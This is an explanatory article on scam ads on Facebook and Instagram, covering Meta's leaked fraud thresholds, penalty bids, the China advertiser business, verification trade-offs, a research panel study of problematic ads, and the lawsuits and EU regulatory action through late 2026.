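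Leaked files can also mislead because the reporters saw only a selection of documents, and the public has seen only what the reporters quoted. A proposal in a slide deck may never have become policy, and two teams may define a scam differently. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, they wrote, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Any estimate of how many ads are scams therefore depends heavily on whether staff applied the letter of the policy or its spirit.

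### The 95% threshold

Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and the company banned advertisers only when that estimate was at least 95%. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 advertisers rated at 90% are fraudsters. The threshold spares the 100 or so honest advertisers from a ban, but it also lets the fraudsters keep advertising.

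Among advertisers judged exactly 95% likely to be fraudulent, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest advertiser. Refusing to ban anyone below that threshold makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser does about as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters active. That may be reasonable for minor scams, since a small shop can lose its livelihood with its account. It is hard to defend for frauds that empty people's savings, and the platform doesn't bear those losses.

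Meta also gave known offenders some leniency. According to a 2024 document, it blocked small advertisers only after flagging them for financial fraud at least eight times. Some big spenders received more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Reuters reports no specific response from Meta about the eight-flag threshold or the strikes.

Meta chose to charge suspected scammers more. At 90%, a platform could also hold the ads back until the advertiser proves its identity, instead of banning it. This would delay an honest business by a few days.

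### Penalty bids

Meta introduced *penalty bids* in 2024. An advertiser that looks fraudulent but falls below the threshold for removal has to pay more to win an auction. The formula isn't public, so the following example assumes, for illustration, that Meta subtracts the penalty from the auction score, like Google's β.

A scam advertiser bids $5 per click on an ad with a predicted click rate of 2%, so the ad scores 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. The best rival, an honest ad, scores 0.06. The scam ad wins, and its advertiser pays 0.06 / 0.02 = $3.00 per click. A penalty of 0.03 lowers the scam ad's score to 0.07. It still wins, but the advertiser now pays (0.06 + 0.03) / 0.02 = $4.50 per click. With a bid of $4 and the same click rate, the penalty lowers the score from 0.08 to 0.05, and the scam ad loses.

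| Scam ad's bid | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Wins at $3.00 per click; Meta earns $60 per 1,000 impressions | Wins at $4.50 per click; Meta earns $90 |
| $4 | Wins at $3.00 per click; Meta earns $60 | Loses; Meta earns $50 from the rival |

The penalty stops one scam ad from being shown and raises Meta's income from the other by 50%. In this example, Meta's total income would fall only if the penalty stopped more than three scam ads for each one that still ran.

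Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests it reduced scam reports and slightly lowered ad revenue. If so, the penalty did not increase Meta's profit overall, though it recovered some of the money Meta would have lost by banning the same advertisers.

As with β, an advertiser that makes enough money per click can still win auctions despite a fixed penalty. A seller of fake handbags may not be able to afford $4.50, but a gang that takes $50,000 from a single victim can. The ads that still run may therefore be the more harmful ones, and people who see them get no warning that Meta suspects the advertiser.

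Meta applied the policy even to Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers. Meta found in 2024 that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging it more. Reuters visited the firm's registered address and found a residential street in a mountain town, with no headquarters. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

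### How one click brings more scam ads

Meta's staff wrote that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system is designed to match ads to a user's interests. This follows from the way the auction works. Suppose an advertiser bids $2 per click for a fake investment ad, which needs a score above 0.03 to win. For most people the ad's predicted click rate is 1%, so it scores 0.02 (2 × 0.01) and loses. Maria clicks on a similar ad, and the model raises its prediction for her to 3%. The ad now scores 0.06 and wins. If she clicks again, the prediction may rise further.

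The prediction that Maria is three times as likely to click may be accurate, so better calibration would not protect her. A payment to a fraudulent shop can make matters worse, because if the shop reports its sales to Meta as honest shops do, the payment looks like a successful conversion.

Meta could weaken this loop by ignoring clicks on ads that it later removes as scams, or by showing people who click on them fewer ads from unknown sellers. Reuters didn't report how many extra scam ads a click brings.

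### Advertisers in China

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them abroad. These companies brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta's staff estimated that about 19% of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, whose ads get special protection. When software flags an ad from one of these agencies, the ad stays up until a person reviews it, which can take days. Staff wrote that this was long enough for scammers to reach a huge audience.

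In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the banned share from 19% to 9%. Meta then asked the team to pause. A late-2024 document attributes this to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). The company disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16%.

Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg didn't order its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) adds that Meta had removed or rejected more than 46 million ads from Chinese resellers in 18 months. Meta also said it had detected over 99% of the resellers' violating accounts itself. That percentage covers only accounts that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how many went undetected.

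The documents leave Zuckerberg's intentions unclear, but they are better evidence that enforcement worked, because the share of banned ads fell while the team was active and rose after it stopped. A difference of 10 percentage points in that share was worth about $1.8 billion a year to Meta, assuming no honest advertiser took the same ad space. In May 2025, an employee asked whether Meta would punish large agencies whose accounts ran many banned ads. A colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Meta said the figures in that document were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

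Horwitz tested the system. Three resellers each set him up with an ad account for $30 or less, although he had told them he meant to break Meta's rules. His ads asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year, and they reached over 20,000 users. Meta's AI tool suggested improving the ads with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

### Verification and displaced scams

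Checking every advertiser's identity would make it harder for banned scammers to return under another name. Meta's staff estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue from advertisers who could not or would not pass. According to the documents, Meta chose to check all advertisers only where the law requires it. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

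Taiwan made verification compulsory for all advertisers, and Singapore has a similar rule. In tests, Meta found that scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore fell immediately by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports falls over a year of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but by then it was also scanning ads with its own software and had opened a portal for public reports.

Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries at once, so when Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in the other countries. Meta staff wrote that the revenue moved to those countries and that "this would go for harm as well". A national rule can therefore protect a country's own residents partly at the expense of people elsewhere.

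Regulators have trouble checking any of this from outside. In 2024, Meta's staff noticed that Japanese officials were searching the Ad Library, the company's public ad archive, for scams. The staff repeated the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up, to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this was not misleading, because the deleted ads also disappear from Facebook and Instagram.

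Both accounts can be true. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the usual searches would find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces the number of scam ads by only 5%, but the same searches would then return none. An archive that the platform cleans in this way is no longer a fair sample, so researchers need another way to find out which ads people see.

### A panel of Facebook users

Researchers can see which ads people are shown by asking volunteers to share them. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues recruited 184 Americans, 132 of whom contributed enough ads to study. A browser extension recorded the ads in each participant's Facebook feed for three months between November 2021 and September 2022, along with Facebook's explanation of how the advertiser had targeted the participant. The researchers and two trained students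 sorted a random sample of 32,587 ads by hand, checking the advertiser's website and customer reviews before calling an ad deceptive. Participants then said which of their ads they disliked.

| Type of ad | Share of sorted ads | Share of responses expressing dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, such as likely scams | 1.8% | 49% |
| Clickbait | 3.9% | 49% |
| Possibly banned by Facebook's rules | 0.8% | 50% |
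| Sensitive, such as loans, gambling, alcohol or weight loss | 6.9% | 44% |
| Neutral | 68.5% | 29% |

The researchers call the first four types problematic. These made up about 12% of the ads the average participant saw, but they were unevenly spread. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of the deceptive impressions, while 60 received 80% of the neutral ones. A feedback loop in which clicking on scam ads brings more of them would produce this kind of concentration, but other causes could too.

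Problematic ads took up 5.1 percentage points more of the feed for people born before 1980 than for younger participants. The share was 6.4 points lower for women than for men, mostly because women saw fewer financial ads, a category that includes useful savings accounts as well as expensive loans. The share of clickbait was 1.3 points higher for Black participants.

Advertisers caused some of this, since they included older people in their target audiences more often for deceptive and clickbait ads than for neutral ones. To isolate the platform's part, Ali and colleagues looked at the roughly one ad in five whose advertiser had left the audience open to every adult in the United States. Among these ads, the share that was problematic was still 7.7 percentage points higher for older participants (95% confidence interval 2 to 13), and the share that was deceptive was 2.8 points higher for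 Hispanic participants.

The first result is fairly convincing evidence that delivery steers bad ads towards older people, but it can't show why. Older users may click on them more, or fewer honest advertisers may be competing to reach them. The second result is weaker because it depends on 16 Hispanic participants and is one of 36 estimates in the same analysis, about two of which would look significant by chance alone.

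The panel's figure of 1.8%, or 2.6% with the possibly banned ads added, is well below Meta's 10.1%, but the two aren't directly comparable. Meta's staff measured a share of worldwide revenue in 2024, including illegal gambling, while the panel measured a share of ads on American computers two or three years earlier. The gap could be because Meta's estimate was too broad, as the company claims, but it could also be because scams have increased since 2022 or are more common in other countries.

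Panels have their own biases. This one covered only Facebook on a desktop or laptop, left out people who block ads, and depended on people willing to let researchers record their feeds. The recruitment method also changed the ads participants saw. Some had joined by responding to a Facebook ad for the study, and 7.9% of the sorted ads were for research studies. This looks like a harmless version of the loop that Meta's staff described. The researchers removed those ads from the analysis.

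### Gambling, alcohol and diet ads

The panel's ads included 631 sensitive ads that were not financial, for products such as alcohol, online slot machines and weight-loss programmes. Ali and colleagues found no significant difference in who saw them by age, race, gender or education. They analysed these products as one group, so opposite differences in gambling and diet ads, for example, could have cancelled each other out.

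Advertisers targeted their ads more narrowly here. The median ad could reach 49.9 million people, compared with 117.9 million for a neutral ad. As many as a quarter of the ads used Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds people similar to those on a list the advertiser supplies. A casino that uploads a list of its most frequent players may therefore target other people who gamble heavily without asking to.

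Comparisons between demographic groups would miss that, because heavy gamblers and people with eating disorders are a small part of every group, but researchers can reach them through interviews. In 2022, Liza Gak and two colleagues interviewed 15 people with histories of dieting, body stigma or disordered eating, who said weight-loss ads had lowered their self-esteem and made them more anxious about food and exercise. The sample is too small to show how common these effects are.

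Facebook offers a "See less" setting for some ad topics. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) tested it on ads about weight control and parenting. Participants each shared eight ads from their feeds, and a randomly chosen group then used the setting. All participants shared seven more ads in each of two later rounds, about a week apart. The setting did not significantly reduce the number of ads on either topic. With only 22 ads per person, the study may not have detected a small reduction, though a small reduction would not be enough for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

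### Teenagers' moods

The best-known claim about harmful targeting is that Facebook helped advertisers reach teenagers when they felt low. In May 2017, the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document by two Facebook executives in Australia. According to the newspaper, the document explained how the company could tell from posts, photos and other activity when people as young as 14 felt stressed, anxious or worthless.

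Facebook denied that it offered tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. The company admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, repeated the accusation to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She said the company could detect when a teenage girl deleted a selfie and treat that as a good moment to show her a beauty ad. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

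The leaked document is good evidence that some staff thought advertisers would value this information. It doesn't show that an advertiser could buy ads based on it, and no outside experiment has measured this. But Facebook's denial was also narrow. A model trained on recent actions could learn that certain late-night behaviour goes with more clicks on beauty ads, just as a model can infer someone's religion indirectly.

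In January 2023, Meta announced that it would soon choose ads for teenagers using only their age and location, and not their activity on its apps. If it does, the ads it shows a teenager can no longer depend on the teenager's mood. Researchers could test whether Meta has made the change by registering two sets of accounts as teenagers of the same age in the same place, using each set differently, and comparing the ads shown to them.

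### Other platforms

No large platform publishes how common scam ads are on its service, so comparisons depend on indirect measures, most of which are unfavourable to Meta. In April 2025, Meta staff studied online forums where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Consultants hired by Meta to examine its China business reported that TikTok was stricter and that Google required thorough identity checks. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's 70% is a share of revenue, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

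A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. Singapore's police reported in February 2024 that over 90% of the country's social-media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. These figures don't adjust for how many people use each service, and they include scams that begin with a message or a classified listing instead of an ad.

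Platformer compares the 134 million scam ads that Meta removed in 2025, up to early November, with the 415 million that Google removed in 2024, and takes the difference as a sign that Meta does worse. This is weak evidence either way, since a platform can remove more scam ads because it searches harder for them or because scammers submit more.

### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

People who lost money to scam ads have mostly failed in court so far. In June 2026, a federal judge threw out a case over fraudulent property ads on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). In another proposed class action, the plaintiffs argued that Meta's AI tools enabled investment scams. That case failed the same month because federal securities law barred its state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*.

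Meta relied on Section 230's protection for other people's content in a case over fake investment ads that used real advisers' faces (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026). In August, a California judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in suits brought by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. In September, three people who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams sued Meta (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026).

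The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025, California's Santa Clara County followed in May 2026, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to do so. According to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, the state's two main accusations are that Meta helped to create, refine and target the ads and that it misled the public about how well it was fighting them.

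Both accusations seem designed to get around Section 230, which doesn't protect a company's own content. Tools that write or improve ads, like the one that offered Horwitz new text, could support the first accusation. The second concerns Meta's own statements, but that may not be enough to avoid Section 230. In a case about scam apps rather than ads, plaintiffs accused Google of falsely promoting its app store as safe. A court dismissed the claims under Section 230 but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

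Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). It said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads and expanded advertiser verification over the past year.

The largest potential penalty is in Europe. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to protect people from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads and billions of impressions in the EU. According to the preliminary finding, Meta had not properly assessed the risk, had failed to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and had given users poor reporting tools. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers.

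Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The company can now inspect the Commission's file and reply before any final decision. A fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. That would be 12 times the penalties Meta's staff expected, and more than the $7 billion a year they thought the riskiest scam ads brought in. If Meta responds by verifying advertisers only in the EU, its own tests in Taiwan suggest some of the blocked ads would run in other countries instead.
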